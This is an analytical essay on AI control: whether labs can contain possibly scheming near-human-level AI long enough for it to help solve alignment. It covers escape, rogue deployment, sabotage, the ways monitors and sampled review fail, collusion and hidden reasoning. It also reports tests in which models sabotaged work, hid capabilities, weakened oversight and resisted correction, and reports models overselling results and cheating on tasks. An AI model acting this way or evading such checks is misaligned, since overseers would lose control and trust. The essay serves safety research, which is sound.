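# Whether AI control can contain misaligned near-human-level AI long enough to help solve alignment

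## The proposal to use AI that cannot be trusted

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that deals with systems whose intentions nobody can check. Its safety measures are meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an AI is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with those of its developers, and tries to subvert the measures. Some researchers also propose that a laboratory take AI about as capable as skilled human researchers, assume that it may be hostile, contain it, and set it to work on making later, stronger AI safe. They chiefly have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person or team in nearly every field.

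Nobody today has a method for aligning a superintelligence. A lot of competent AI labour might find one, but it would come from systems whose honesty is in doubt. AI safety researchers have argued since early 2024 over whether a plan to use these systems can work and whether trying it would make the world safer.

### Alignment, control and scheming

In January 2024, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, argued for AI control in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. They describe two ways a lab could be safe from its own models. Alignment aims to give models goals that don't lead them to try to cause a catastrophe, while control aims to ensure that models fail if they do try. An AI can cause a catastrophe on purpose only if both alignment and control fail. For example, if a lab thought its model had a 20% chance of trying and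 a 10% chance of succeeding if it tried, the risk would be 2%, and halving either number would halve the risk. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think control deserves at least about as much investment as alignment, and in 2024 they expected it to be much more tractable than alignment over the following eight years.

Control researchers worry most about scheming. In the usual sense of the word, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in a 2023 report, a scheming AI performs well and looks aligned in training and tests in order to gain power later. An aligned model and a competent schemer behave alike whenever somebody may be watching, so a lab cannot tell from a clean test record which of the two it has. Short of a scientific breakthrough, the only way Redwood Research knew to rule out scheming with confidence was to show that a model was too weak for it. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023,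 was not capable enough to keep up such a deception. Control researchers call models that weak "trusted" and the rest "untrusted", meaning that the lab cannot tell whether they are scheming.

Control depends on a model's abilities, which are easier to test than its intentions. Greenblatt said in Filan's interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024) that nobody knows how an AI represents its intentions internally, so nobody knows whether training on better feedback, for example, makes a model more or less inclined to work against its developers. To test abilities, a lab can ask skilled testers to play the hostile model, look for its most damaging strategy, and estimate how often that strategy would succeed. Where testing suggests less than a 1% chance of catastrophe from a scheming model, Redwood Research would put the real figure at 5% to 20%, because the testing itself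 may have gone wrong.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt compare the proposal with how a careful company protects itself from its own staff. The company has no reliable way to confirm that every employee is loyal, so instead of trying, it assumes that an attacker has compromised some of them. It lists the attackers it might face (outsiders, contractors, customers, employees) and the resources each could have. It also lists what must never happen, such as certain files leaving its servers. It then argues, for each kind of attacker, that even the attacker's best strategy for causing one of these outcomes would probably fail. A lab that practised control would run the same analysis with its own models on the list of attackers.

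The comparison describes the method well but understates the problem of scale. A company's spies are a few people among many honest colleagues, whereas Greenblatt told Filan that he pictures AIs doing far more of a lab's work than its human staff by the time control becomes critical. Copies of one model may also have the same aims. However, a lab can watch its models much more closely than any employer watches its staff, and a model that makes a clumsy attempt at subversion will seldom get a second chance.

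An AI developer must never let an AI escape, which means running or acting outside the systems the developer oversees, for instance after copying its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to a machine elsewhere. The developer must also prevent rogue internal deployment, in which an AI runs unmonitored on the developer's own computers. An AI that does research can also sabotage it, perhaps so that the next model serves the present model's aims instead of people's. Shlegeris thought that if a lab could keep its models inside and under its authority, the rest of the case for safety would probably be relatively easy to make, at least for models that are not wildly superhuman. Greenblatt was not so sure that sabotage was easier to deal with than escape or rogue deployment.

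Redwood Research proposes the standard that a scheming AI "won't successfully cause a catastrophe before we catch it", so catching the AI in time counts as success. Greenblatt told Filan he hoped the lab would then stop and report what it had found, and that the world would decide carefully when to resume building powerful AI. He acknowledged that this might be too optimistic.

### From containment to alignment research

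Containment alone only postpones the problem, as Oliver Habryka argued in a dialogue with Greenblatt, *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* Habryka runs LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place. He said that control lets people get work out of AIs they cannot trust and learn from whatever goes wrong. But the safeguards will by default fail at some point as the AIs grow more competent, so the work has to produce something of lasting value. Habryka named three candidates: a solution to alignment, a way of controlling much smarter systems, or help getting the world to agree on how careful to be. Greenblatt accepted this summary.

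Redwood has a term for AI that could deliver such things. "Transformatively useful" AI can substantially reduce the risk from the AIs that come after it, most likely by speeding up research and some other work by a large factor, perhaps thirtyfold. The same labour could also harden computer security, look for misbehaving AI elsewhere, or help governments enforce limits on development. Alignment research is the use on which most of the hope rests, and the plan built on it runs through five steps:

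1. A lab has near-human-level models, about as capable as skilled people at research or slightly more so, and cannot rule out that they are scheming.
2. Control stops these models from causing a catastrophe while leaving them enough freedom to be useful.
3. The models do alignment research, and the lab gets real effort out of them even if they would rather hold back.
4. The research is good enough to align stronger AI, and people can tell that it is.
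5. The lab finishes the research and puts it to use before anyone, itself included, builds AI too capable to control.

Each of the sections that follow tests one of these steps or one objection to the plan.

The first step describes the lab's situation, and the plan works only if the other four steps hold. If each of the four had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole plan would succeed about 41% of the time. The 80% is again only an example. The failures also differ in severity. A capable AI that escapes may cause an immediate, irreversible catastrophe. Models that quietly do poor work waste time the lab may not have. Research that is wrong but looks right could be as deadly as an escape, because the lab may rely on it to build a superintelligence.

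The control window is the range of capability in which an AI could take over without control measures but cannot with them. Shlegeris and Greenblatt grant that this window closes at some level of capability. After that comes a handover, when people stop checking AI work and rely on the AI's own trustworthiness. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that once systems reach a certain level, people will by default have to defer to AIs on approximately all safety work, and will have to do so quickly. A lab that follows the plan is therefore using AI it cannot trust to produce trustworthy AI before the window closes.

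Making unwilling AIs work also raises a moral problem. Greenblatt told Habryka that it seemed "decently evil" to use AIs that really do not want to work for their developers, and that he would like to make some kind of deal with them to get their consent.

### Boxing and superalignment

The idea of confining a dangerous AI is older than the term "control". Filan recalled that about ten years earlier, AI safety researchers had talked a lot about "boxing" an AI, meaning putting it where it could do very little. Greenblatt replied that control could in some sense be renamed "boxing", but that the older word would mislead because people who used it tended to imagine a very powerful system under extreme restrictions. He and Shlegeris imagine systems closer to human ability, with fairly broad freedom to act, because an AI that can do almost nothing cannot do much research either. They also rely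 on observing the AI across many situations and on help from weaker models that they consider safe, and the word "boxing" suggests neither.

The idea of having AI do alignment research comes from a different source, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a new team on 5 July. They wrote that existing alignment methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people will not be able to supervise AI much smarter than themselves. They proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

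That plan required the automated researcher to be aligned before it started. Leike and Sutskever meant to train it for that purpose, search its behaviour and internals for problems, and deliberately train some misaligned models to confirm that their tests would catch the worst cases. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, introduced the goal as a *trustworthy* human-level researcher that would solve the rest of the problem. Shlegeris and Greenblatt kept the idea of an automated researcher but dropped the requirement that it be trustworthy. Redwood Research's *Reading List* names a December 2023 paper, which tested the approach on simple programming tasks, as the original one on control. The essay published the following month turned the approach into a strategy for labs.

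### The critics

Some critics of control share its proponents' fear of superintelligence. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that scheming by early AI is only a small part of the danger. He expects early systems to produce plausible but faulty research, which he calls slop, and expects a lab to believe it. Jan Kulveit argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) that control would remove early warnings, meaning incidents serious enough to make labs, governments or the public act but mild enough to survive. Habryka worries about how the strategy affects the people who follow it. He told Greenblatt that researchers who judge their field by the work they get out of AI will keep wanting more capable AI, and that labs will mostly use control methods to speed up AI development. He also fears that researchers who deal with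 schemers every day will find their own thinking about alignment under constant attack.

Shlegeris called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of control's main limitations and said that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". But he did not accept the post as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research. About eight months later, Wentworth observed that they had identified their disagreement but never debated it. Wentworth thinks that scheming in early transformative AI is either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris thinks the opposite.

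### A danger nobody has yet confirmed

Nobody has shown any model to be a persistent schemer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says studies have not demonstrated that the frontier models now in use hold lasting goals incompatible with human safety or control. In staged tests, though, models have concealed their capabilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion to reach a goal under pressure. The UK government's AI Security Institute cast models as research agents inside an AI company and tested whether they would continue sabotage already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advises caution with these figures, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

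Greenblatt does not claim to have found a scheming model. His essay of April 2026, which rests mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that oversell their results, play down problems and, on very hard tasks, often cheat. He would call a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest. He attributes the behaviour mainly to training that rewarded the appearance of success, and does not think it reflects coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. A few months later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), he described the AIs at the start of automated AI research as "not malicious per se". He thought coherent scheming pretty likely only once systems are very superhuman.

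Much of the argument over control is therefore about what a lab could do if its near-human-level models were scheming. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence against scheming, since a good schemer would avoid detection. The visible sloppiness of current models is also mild evidence against it, because an AI waiting for its chance would have good reason to look reliable. If Greenblatt is right, scheming might appear only after the period in which control works best. Safeguards would then matter less in that period than the 2024 essay supposed, and the outcome would depend more on the quality of the research, which is Wentworth's focus. The safeguards would still be useful, since an AI can break through its limits without any long-term plan, as several incidents in 2026 showed.

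The question has become pressing because AI agents already do much of the labs' engineering. Greenblatt thinks current models can match mediocre human researchers in machine learning, and he expects AI to take over all of AI research and development around 2030 or 2031. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assessed the risk of rogue deployments by the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part in the assessment.

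## How capable an AI can be and still be controlled

Control can help only if some AI is strong enough to do important safety research but too weak to get past its safeguards. Redwood Research argued in its 2024 essay that labs will build such AI before they build anything stronger. It compared the point at which AI becomes transformatively useful with the points at which it becomes "very dangerous" and "uncontrollable". Without countermeasures, a very dangerous AI could cause an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity would never recover. An uncontrollable AI is so good at evading safeguards, or sabotaging tests of them, that no lab could realistically control it. It might still be safe, but only for another reason, such as being aligned.

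Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect models to become very dangerous and transformatively useful before they become uncontrollable. Control would be of little use if the order were different. Shlegeris told Filan that AI that wasn't dangerous would pose no safety problem, and that people should not turn on dangerous AI that wasn't useful. If models became uncontrollable before they became useful, safeguards would work only on models too weak to help.

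AIs will probably become dangerous at about the same time as they become useful, because both depend on the same skills. An AI that can speed up alignment research, harden computer systems and help enforce international agreements needs broad knowledge, the ability to plan and write software, and a good understanding of its own situation. According to the essay, these jobs are about as hard as surviving and spreading as an independent agent while gathering power, so an AI that could do them could probably do that too.

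It is harder to show that useful AI will still be controllable. Shlegeris asked Filan to imagine a huge supply of cheap, fast human labour that might be disloyal. Such labour would transform research, but it would also be very dangerous, since people have carried out every takeover in history. Yet after considering which jobs a lab would give these workers and how closely it could watch them, Shlegeris and Greenblatt conclude that it would be very hard for the workers to escape or seize the data centre. Shlegeris acknowledged that this argument is not valid on its own, because AIs are not people. The case for control therefore depends on how AIs will differ from people.

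### Useful without being wildly superhuman

Redwood Research calls an ability "qualitatively wildly superhuman" if a team of people, given months and good tools, could not work out how the AI's output has its effect, or could not have produced it themselves. It cites Move 37 by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as an example of a move that people did not see coming. Such an ability is harmless in Go, but in hacking, in persuasion, or in manipulating scientific results and conceptual arguments, it would probably defeat control, because reviewers could not tell whether an output was safe and testers could not estimate what the model was able to do.

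Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that early useful AIs will not be wildly superhuman at everything. AIs about as good as top human scientists would already be transformatively useful, because a lab could run a huge number of copies cheaply and fast. A lab that reached wildly superhuman AI would therefore have had a weaker but useful model first. The argument fails if the lab can get human-level work only from a model whose full ability is far above human level. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think that unlikely, since training on good human demonstrations should get human-level work out of weaker models.

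A model could also be ordinary in most fields but far better than humans in a dangerous one. A lab might cause this deliberately, for example by training a general-purpose model to design proteins in ways nobody can follow. Shlegeris and Greenblatt concede that control could not make such a model's proteins safe to use. They would keep the protein skill in a separate tool, and they note that the most valuable safety work does not seem to require superhuman skill in dangerous fields.

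A lab might also make dangerous skills outpace general ability by accident. If the only training text available were chat logs of people extorting one another, almost any useful model would also be good at extortion. Real training data is not like that, and the essay predicts that dangerous skills will rise roughly in step with general ability as long as nobody trains for them much harder than for everything else. Persuasion is a plausible exception, because models learn from an enormous record of human conversation. But the essay argues that evolution has probably prepared people better for resisting persuasion than for doing modern science, so science may still be easier for a model than persuading people.

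These are reasonable expectations, but the evidence behind them was thin in 2024. The essay says that language models had strengths similar to people's across broad tasks such as programming and research, but that this rested on few data points. A model that gets most of its ability by imitating how people think will tend to be good and bad at the same things as people. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt put the chance that early transformatively useful AI would get a large part of its ability this way at perhaps 30% to 40%, so labs could not count on it.

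### Few chances to practise

A model without wildly superhuman skill in a dangerous field could still get around its safeguards by ordinary means. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are optimistic on this point but find their optimism hard to justify briefly. Every control technique they have considered fails under some conditions, and their confidence comes from working through many cases in which a careful lab combined several techniques.

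Much of the case for controlling a capable model rests on how little it can practise. Shlegeris and Greenblatt compare the lab with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that protects enormous sums from thieves. A thief can prepare for as long as he likes, and if he fails, he can try again from a new internet address. A model that fails may expose itself, and the lab can then study the attempt, retrain the model or shut it down. The model also knows less than a thief might, because it cannot be sure what defences it faces, whether the situation is real, or whether other copies of it would choose the same plan. Shlegeris and Greenblatt still think the lab's task is probably harder than Coinbase's overall.

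A made-up example shows how much the lack of practice could matter. Suppose each attempt to escape has a 5% chance of succeeding, the lab notices 90% of failed attempts, and it stops using the model as soon as it notices one. If the model keeps trying until it escapes or gets caught, it has about a 5.5% chance of escaping. If the lab notices only 10% of failures, that chance rises to about 34%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If the lab notices none, the model eventually escapes. The 5.5% figure also depends on the lab actually stopping and on the model not learning from unnoticed failures.

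A model's uncertainty about whether an opportunity to misbehave is real has become a weaker defence since 2024. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that abilities and behaviours that undermine control are now a major challenge to safety testing in practice, especially models' awareness of being evaluated (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Shlegeris and Greenblatt had assumed that a model at work would meet many fake opportunities to misbehave and very few real ones, and would have to tell them apart quickly and almost without error. Recognising an artificial test is easier than that, so their argument still partly holds, but a lab can no longer assume that its tests look real.

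### The gap between overseers and the strongest model

A lab can check its strongest models with people and with weaker models that it trusts. People do not become more capable from one model generation to the next, and the trusted models cannot improve very far, since a lab trusts them only because they are too weak to scheme. In 2024 the trusted model was GPT-4. Shlegeris and Greenblatt called their confidence in it a central assumption, and said they would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were colluding against its developers. As the strongest models pull further ahead of these overseers, control must eventually fail. Shlegeris and Greenblatt's essay gives no figure for how wide the gap can grow before that happens.

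In a later essay on restricting what AIs are able to do, Carlsmith calls a strategy superhuman if people could not have thought of it in advance, or could not recognise it as harmful while the AI was carrying it out. Overseers can cope with a plan they would never have invented only if they recognise it as harmful when they see it. AI near the human level has fewer plans that overseers would fail to recognise, and Carlsmith regards working with such AI as one of humanity's most promising paths. But he also expects its abilities to be uneven, so a model that is ordinary in most fields might still have a plan in one field that no reviewer would spot.

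Even reviewers who can recognise every harmful action may not have time to check everything a model does. Greenblatt told Filan that if people continually review 1% of a model's actions and find nothing wrong, the model can only rarely be doing things that a person would catch. This is a good safeguard against harm that takes many actions. At that rate, if the lab picks actions to review at random, reviewers have less than a 1% chance of missing every action in a harmful plan that takes 500 actions, but about a 90% chance if the plan takes ten. Carlsmith also notes that review can miss plans that need only a few actions, and adds that a reviewer who sees a harmful action may see it too late.

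The remedy for both problems is cheaper and faster oversight by AI. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers already use AI increasingly to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and warn that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system. If the overseeing model is as capable as the one it watches, the lab has narrowed the gap in ability but can no longer rule out that the overseer is scheming too. Carlsmith thinks labs can do something to prevent collusion among weaker models. He calls trying this with superintelligence an extremely dicey game, since the models could find superhuman ways to collude, just as they could to escape.

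Some people who are optimistic about alignment think trusted models can become more capable too. If today's best models are aligned, they can monitor the next generation, which will be only slightly smarter, and each generation can confirm that the next can be trusted. This might work, but it requires knowing that the first model is aligned, and control was meant for labs that don't know that.

New models may be harder to oversee even when their developer considers them fairly safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's judgement that the risk of serious harm from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions is very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic also found that the model far exceeds its predecessors in autonomous research and engineering. The institute concludes that monitoring, evaluating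 and controlling the model have become harder.

Cost also limits how capable a model a lab can control. In 2024, Shlegeris and Greenblatt guessed that control would take about 10% of a company's resources when AI had doubled the speed of the company's work. They warned that nobody could estimate this well until someone had seriously tried it. A model is uncontrollable in practice if containing it would make it useless or require more spending than the lab will accept.

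### Why a measured 1% may mean 5% to 20%

A lab can use the ordering claim only if it can tell whether its model is still weak enough to control. To find out, it relies on testers who play the part of a hostile model. They have more time than the model, know more about the safeguards and can try again after a failure. If they are at least as good as the model at finding attacks and still don't find a good one, that is evidence that the model would fail too.

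Redwood Research estimates that when tests measure a risk below 1%, the real risk is 5% to 20%. The higher figure allows for the possibility that testers missed an attack or misjudged what the model can do, perhaps because the model deliberately performed badly. The range is a judgement, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt give no derivation for it.

Most of the risk that remains after such a test is therefore the risk that the test was wrong. If the measured risk is 1% and the true risk is 5%, better safeguards that cut the measured risk to 0.1% may hardly change the true one. The lab would gain more from better testers. A low chance of scheming would also help, since the 5% to 20% applies only if the models are scheming. If there is a 10% chance that they are, the overall risk is between 0.5% and 2%. But that 10% is an estimate of the models' intentions, which control was supposed to let the lab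 avoid judging, so control reduces how much depends on that judgement but doesn't remove the need for it.

Testers could widen the safety margin by assuming a far more capable opponent. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected models weaker than transformatively useful AI to pass very conservative tests of this kind, but thought transformatively useful AI would fail them. The discounted figure therefore applies to the models the plan depends on.

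Evaluating capabilities for control is somewhat easier than it looks. In the discussion *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, a defender of control points out that testers need to estimate only what a model can do when it is really trying and has had no practice, not everything that people might get out of it years later with better methods. The same defender still calls this "one of the trickiest and least precise parts of the control proposal".

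Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* gives another reason for caution by expressing doubt that AI companies are very likely to make safety arguments that outsiders can follow. Cautious assumptions are valuable largely because they make such arguments possible. The 5% to 20% range assumes that a lab has run and passed the tests, so it has little bearing on a lab that has not.

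### How wide the control window is

Some alignment researchers think control could work for a while but deserves less effort, because the control window is narrow and comes early. One of them, who would like to see about eight times as much effort go into alignment as into control, explains this with a made-up scale of "intelligence points". Suppose that without any control research, the weakest AI that could take over has 200 points. A basic set of safeguards, chosen to get most of the benefit for a small part of the effort, might raise that to 225. The control window is then the range from 200 to 225, where an AI could take over without the safeguards but not with them. Weaker AIs could not take over either way, and stronger ones could do so despite the safeguards.

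The critic chose 200 to represent a high level of ability because an AI that takes over the world has to escape, gather power and overcome human resistance, probably without training for any of these. Safeguards therefore start to matter only when the AI is very capable, and each further improvement has to stop a more capable one. The critic expects alignment to get harder more slowly, because alignment researchers struggle with training methods and data rather than with an intelligent opponent looking for their mistakes. Others reply that training can work against alignment, since it rewards behaviour that scores well, whether or not it is honest.

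The value of a 25-point window depends on how capable AI must be to become transformatively useful. If the threshold is 180 points, a lab gets useful work from 180 to 225 and needs control only above 200. If it is 210, only 15 points of the window are useful. If it is 230, control adds nothing to the alignment research a lab can get. The ordering claim implies that the threshold is below 225, but not how far below. The critic's 25-point figure is itself a guess.

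Even a narrow window might be worth widening. Supporters of gradual progress argue that each safety measure slightly raises the capability level at which disaster occurs, and that small gains from thousands of people add up. But a higher threshold also means that the first AI to escape would be more capable. The argument also depends on labs moving through the window in small steps. A lab that went from a 195-point model to a 240-point model would skip it.

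Defenders of control have answered the critic in two ways. One defender thinks labs can make takeover much harder than the example allows by preventing rogue deployments, in which an AI runs unmonitored inside a company. Such an AI can plan at length, make its goals more coherent and use the company's resources to sabotage what comes next. Without a rogue deployment, a takeover would require a much stronger AI. When the critic asked why prevention should be so tractable, the defender conceded that rogue deployments were not especially easy to prevent compared with other catastrophes, but was optimistic because of the general advantages of control, such as keeping AIs from thinking in secret and examining their suspicious actions. The defender would still put three or four times as many people on alignment as on control, so the two differ by less than their arguments might suggest.

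The other answer is that control starts to matter before the window opens. A 150-point model could not take over, but if it had lasting goals of its own, it could hold back effort, sabotage experiments or steer alignment research in a bad direction. This might determine whether the 220-point model was aligned. This answer is stronger because it does not depend on how well safeguards work against a very capable AI. But it does depend on fairly weak models having coherent goals worth hiding, and by 2026 Greenblatt thought such goals were likely only in much stronger models. Safeguards can be useful even if a model has no such goals. One participant in the debate supposed that a model cheats on 10% of the tasks that are hardest to check. If monitoring cut that to 2%, the research would improve.

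### Hacking skill since 2024

Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected that models' hacking skill would not far exceed their general ability, and this expectation has been tested harder since 2024 than they could test it. Filan pointed out to them that language models sometimes become good at something nobody intended, such as writing limericks, and asked why they could not likewise become good at breaking out of a data centre. Greenblatt counted this among the top five concerns about control. Shlegeris thought it unlikely because the jump in ability would have to be so large. His example was a model that could write, in one go, a working attack on an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system, in code that would not look odd to a weaker model. Greenblatt added that a model would most likely get that good through a general understanding of code and of the world, and so would already have been very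 useful.

AI models' hacking skill has since risen very fast. Bengio and colleagues report that new models have abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models were performing above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level.

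None of this refutes the claim that hacking skill follows general ability. The same models had also become much better programmers, which is how Greenblatt expected a model to learn to hack. The vulnerability count and the company's rating measure how good models are at hacking, but don't compare that with how good they are at research. The institute's result is closer to a test because it concerns the speed of progress. But models could have improved faster than their earlier trend in other skills as well as in cyber tasks.

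The results also do not show wildly superhuman hacking in Redwood Research's sense. People can usually understand a flaw once someone points it out, and according to the 2024 essay, superiority that comes only from speed or quantity is manageable. Finding flaws openly, with tools and repeated attempts, does not show that a model could hide an attack on its first try from overseers who were looking for one.

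The results do make the essay's expectation less reassuring. In 2024, Shlegeris and Greenblatt were not persuaded that a model about as good at programming as a person would notice unknown flaws just from having read the code in training. That may still be right, but it matters less if a model can find the flaws by looking for them. By 2026, models had reached OpenAI's highest level of concern about hacking, while Greenblatt still rated them as mediocre machine learning researchers. Models had become very good at hacking, the skill most useful for escape, before they were transformatively useful, so the margin between useful and uncontrollable AI looks smaller than it did in 2024.

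The lab can also use the same skill for defence by having its models find and fix flaws in the systems that contain them. This could help a great deal, but Carlsmith warns that an untrusted model might leave some flaws in place on purpose. The lab would need to check the model's work with people, or with trusted models that are worse at finding flaws. Shlegeris and Greenblatt also suggested writing new software that the working models never get to read. The models would not know its flaws in advance, but they could still look for them.

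### Readable reasoning

In 2024, language models could manage hard tasks only by writing out their reasoning in ordinary language. Redwood Research treated this as an important advantage for control, because a model that had to write down a long plan could not easily hide it and could work out only a limited amount without writing. Shlegeris and Greenblatt guessed that GPT-4's hidden processing before each piece of text it wrote was equivalent to perhaps a few seconds of human thought.

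For their purposes, a model's written reasoning could be an incomplete or unfaithful account of how it reached its answer, as long as the model could not reason at length about something else without this becoming apparent. They thought this was true of the models of the time, and that labs should be able to keep it true with measures against hidden messages. They worried separately about reasoning that a model never puts into words. They thought it plausible that transformatively useful AI would depend on such reasoning, and named this as one of the main reasons such AI might be uncontrollable.

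OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra's monitorability had fallen, meaning that overseers can learn less about what the model is doing by watching it reason. This is evidence against the hope that reasoning would stay equally readable as models improved. It does not show that Astra deliberately hides anything, because a model may also become harder to monitor by writing less, writing in a more compressed way, or solving more of a problem without writing at all. Only the last of these is the kind of hidden reasoning that most worried Redwood Research, and a fall in monitorability alone does not show how much of it occurs.

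The amount of hidden reasoning matters. In 2024, Shlegeris and Greenblatt thought control could still work if a model's unreadable reasoning on some tasks were equivalent to about three months of human thought, provided the lab kept that reasoning inside separate projects and made the model state its results in readable form between them. They did not think control could work with the equivalent of a thousand years. Overseers can also watch what a model does, even when its reasoning is less readable.

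Testing may suffer more. The testers' main advantage was time to think, and the 5% to 20% estimate came from a period when a model could think at length only in writing. A model that can plan at length unseen may find attacks that the testers missed. It is also harder to train such a model to show its full ability if it is disposed to hide it. The harder a model is to monitor, the less reason a lab has to treat 20% as the upper end of the range.

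## How much time control would have to buy

The control window lasts months or years, and the plan works only if researchers finish the alignment work in that time. If developers build stronger models as fast as they can, uncontrollable AI may arrive soon after the first transformatively useful AI. In 2024, Redwood Research thought this gap was reasonably likely to be too short, and gave six months or a year as examples. It also thought that a lab could plausibly delay building uncontrollable AI for at least several years, which might be enough.

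How long a lab can delay building stronger AI depends on its rivals. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected other developers to create a large risk of their own one to three years after a few leading developers reach transformatively useful AI. The leaders could spend that time on research if they kept to models they could control. If politics rather than a real outside danger was pushing a lab towards stronger AI, they hoped political support could delay this by at least a few years. They thought turning such support into delay would be only somewhat harder than turning it into money or computing power.

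### The arithmetic

The 2024 essay contains a short calculation of how long the research might take. Suppose a lab needs three months to set up its safeguards. Suppose also that it would need 30 years without AI to do research that made all earlier human work obsolete, and that its AI speeds up research thirtyfold. The research then takes one year, and the whole project takes one year and three months. In general:

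T = s + W/k

Here T is the total time, s is the setup time, W is the time the research would take without AI, and k is the speed-up.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt made up these numbers to argue against rushing to more powerful AI. If AI sped up the research 3,000 times, it would take less than four days, but the setup would still take three months. The lab would save about a year but would have to work with a far more dangerous system.

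The same numbers also show how tight the schedule is. One year and three months is longer than the six to twelve months that might be available at full speed. Rearranging the formula gives the speed-up a lab would need to finish in a given time, k = W/(T − s). For 30 years of research, the results are:

| Time available | Speed-up needed with three months of setup | Speed-up needed if setup is already done |
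|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 120 | 60 |
| 1 year | 40 | 30 |
| 1 year 3 months | 30 | 24 |
| 3 years | about 11 | 10 |
| 10 years | about 3 | 3 |

A lab with three years needs just over a quarter of the speed-up that it would need with one year. If the lab has only six months, having its safeguards ready on the first day halves the speed-up it needs, but with three years this makes little difference. The benefit when time is short is a good reason for labs to practise control on models too weak to need it, as Redwood Research advised.

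Faster AI helps less and less, because each doubling of k halves the research time but not the setup time. Raising k from 30 to 60 saves six months, from 60 to 120 saves three, and from 120 to 240 saves six weeks. Beyond 120, the setup takes longer than the research, and no speed-up can bring the total below the three months that setup takes.

W is the least certain input. Nobody knows how much research alignment needs, and the 30 years is only an assumption. With a thirtyfold speed-up, ten years of research would take seven months in total, while a hundred years would take three years and seven months. The calculation also assumes that the AIs' research is good as well as fast.

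### Work that more AI labour cannot speed up

In the formula, k is the speed-up of the whole research programme, but AI workers directly add only labour. Research also needs experiments, which take computing power and time. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI used about half of its computing power for experiments, a quarter for large training runs and a quarter for serving customers. He thought that once AI does the research, a company might use three-fifths for experiments, a fifth for training and a fifth for running its AI workers. He called this very speculative. But if this is roughly right, AI workers in a lab with a huge AI workforce will still have to wait for chips, and doubling their number will not double the number of experiments.

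Some steps must also wait for others. A researcher cannot study how a model behaves after training until the training has finished. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose that 5% of the 30 years of work, or 18 months, cannot be sped up, and that AI does the rest 30 times faster. The total, including setup, rises from one year and three months to about two years and eight months. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below one year and nine months. For a lab with infinitely fast AI to finish within a year, at most nine months of the work, or 2.5% of the 30 years, could be impossible to speed up.

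Control adds its own delay, because people have to understand the work of AIs they do not trust. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a rough 2026 draft by Greenblatt and a co-author, describes a point beyond which smarter AI would not give a lab more research. The lab would have to hold its AIs back until people understood the results well enough to be sure they were correct. If people needed a month to absorb each year's worth of research, 30 years' worth would take them two and a half years, however fast the AIs worked.

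Alignment research may suffer less than capability research from a shortage of chips. Greenblatt and his co-author expect extra labour to be more useful, relative to extra computing power, in safety work than in capability work. But this advantage is of little use if people can't read the results as fast as they are produced.

### The inputs in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development attributable to AI. AI agents can evidently take over much of a lab's engineering without speeding up its overall work by nearly as much. At a speed-up of 2, the 30 years of research would take 15 years and three months.

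Most of the thirtyfold speed-up has therefore yet to appear, though this doesn't refute the figure, which was meant for transformatively useful AI. To meet even the three-year schedule, a lab would have to raise its speed-up from less than 2 to about 11 while its models were still controllable. Anthropic's measure covers the development of its models in general, so alignment research may speed up by a different amount.

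Greenblatt expects alignment research to speed up less than AI research and development. The roadmap calls AI initially transformative once it makes labour in AI research and development about three times as productive. As that multiplier rises from about 3 to 15, he expects safety research to go about three times as fast on average. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* attributes the difference to safety research being more confused and harder to verify, though better methods of getting good work out of AIs could narrow it.

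In one of Greenblatt's estimates, the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in AI research raised to the power of 0.6, so a fifteenfold speed-up in AI research means about a fivefold speed-up in safety research. If the same rule held at much higher speed-ups, a lab would need to speed up AI research almost 300-fold to make safety research 30 times faster. The rule is too rough to rely on at that level, but Greenblatt expects safety research to fall slightly further behind as speed-ups increase.

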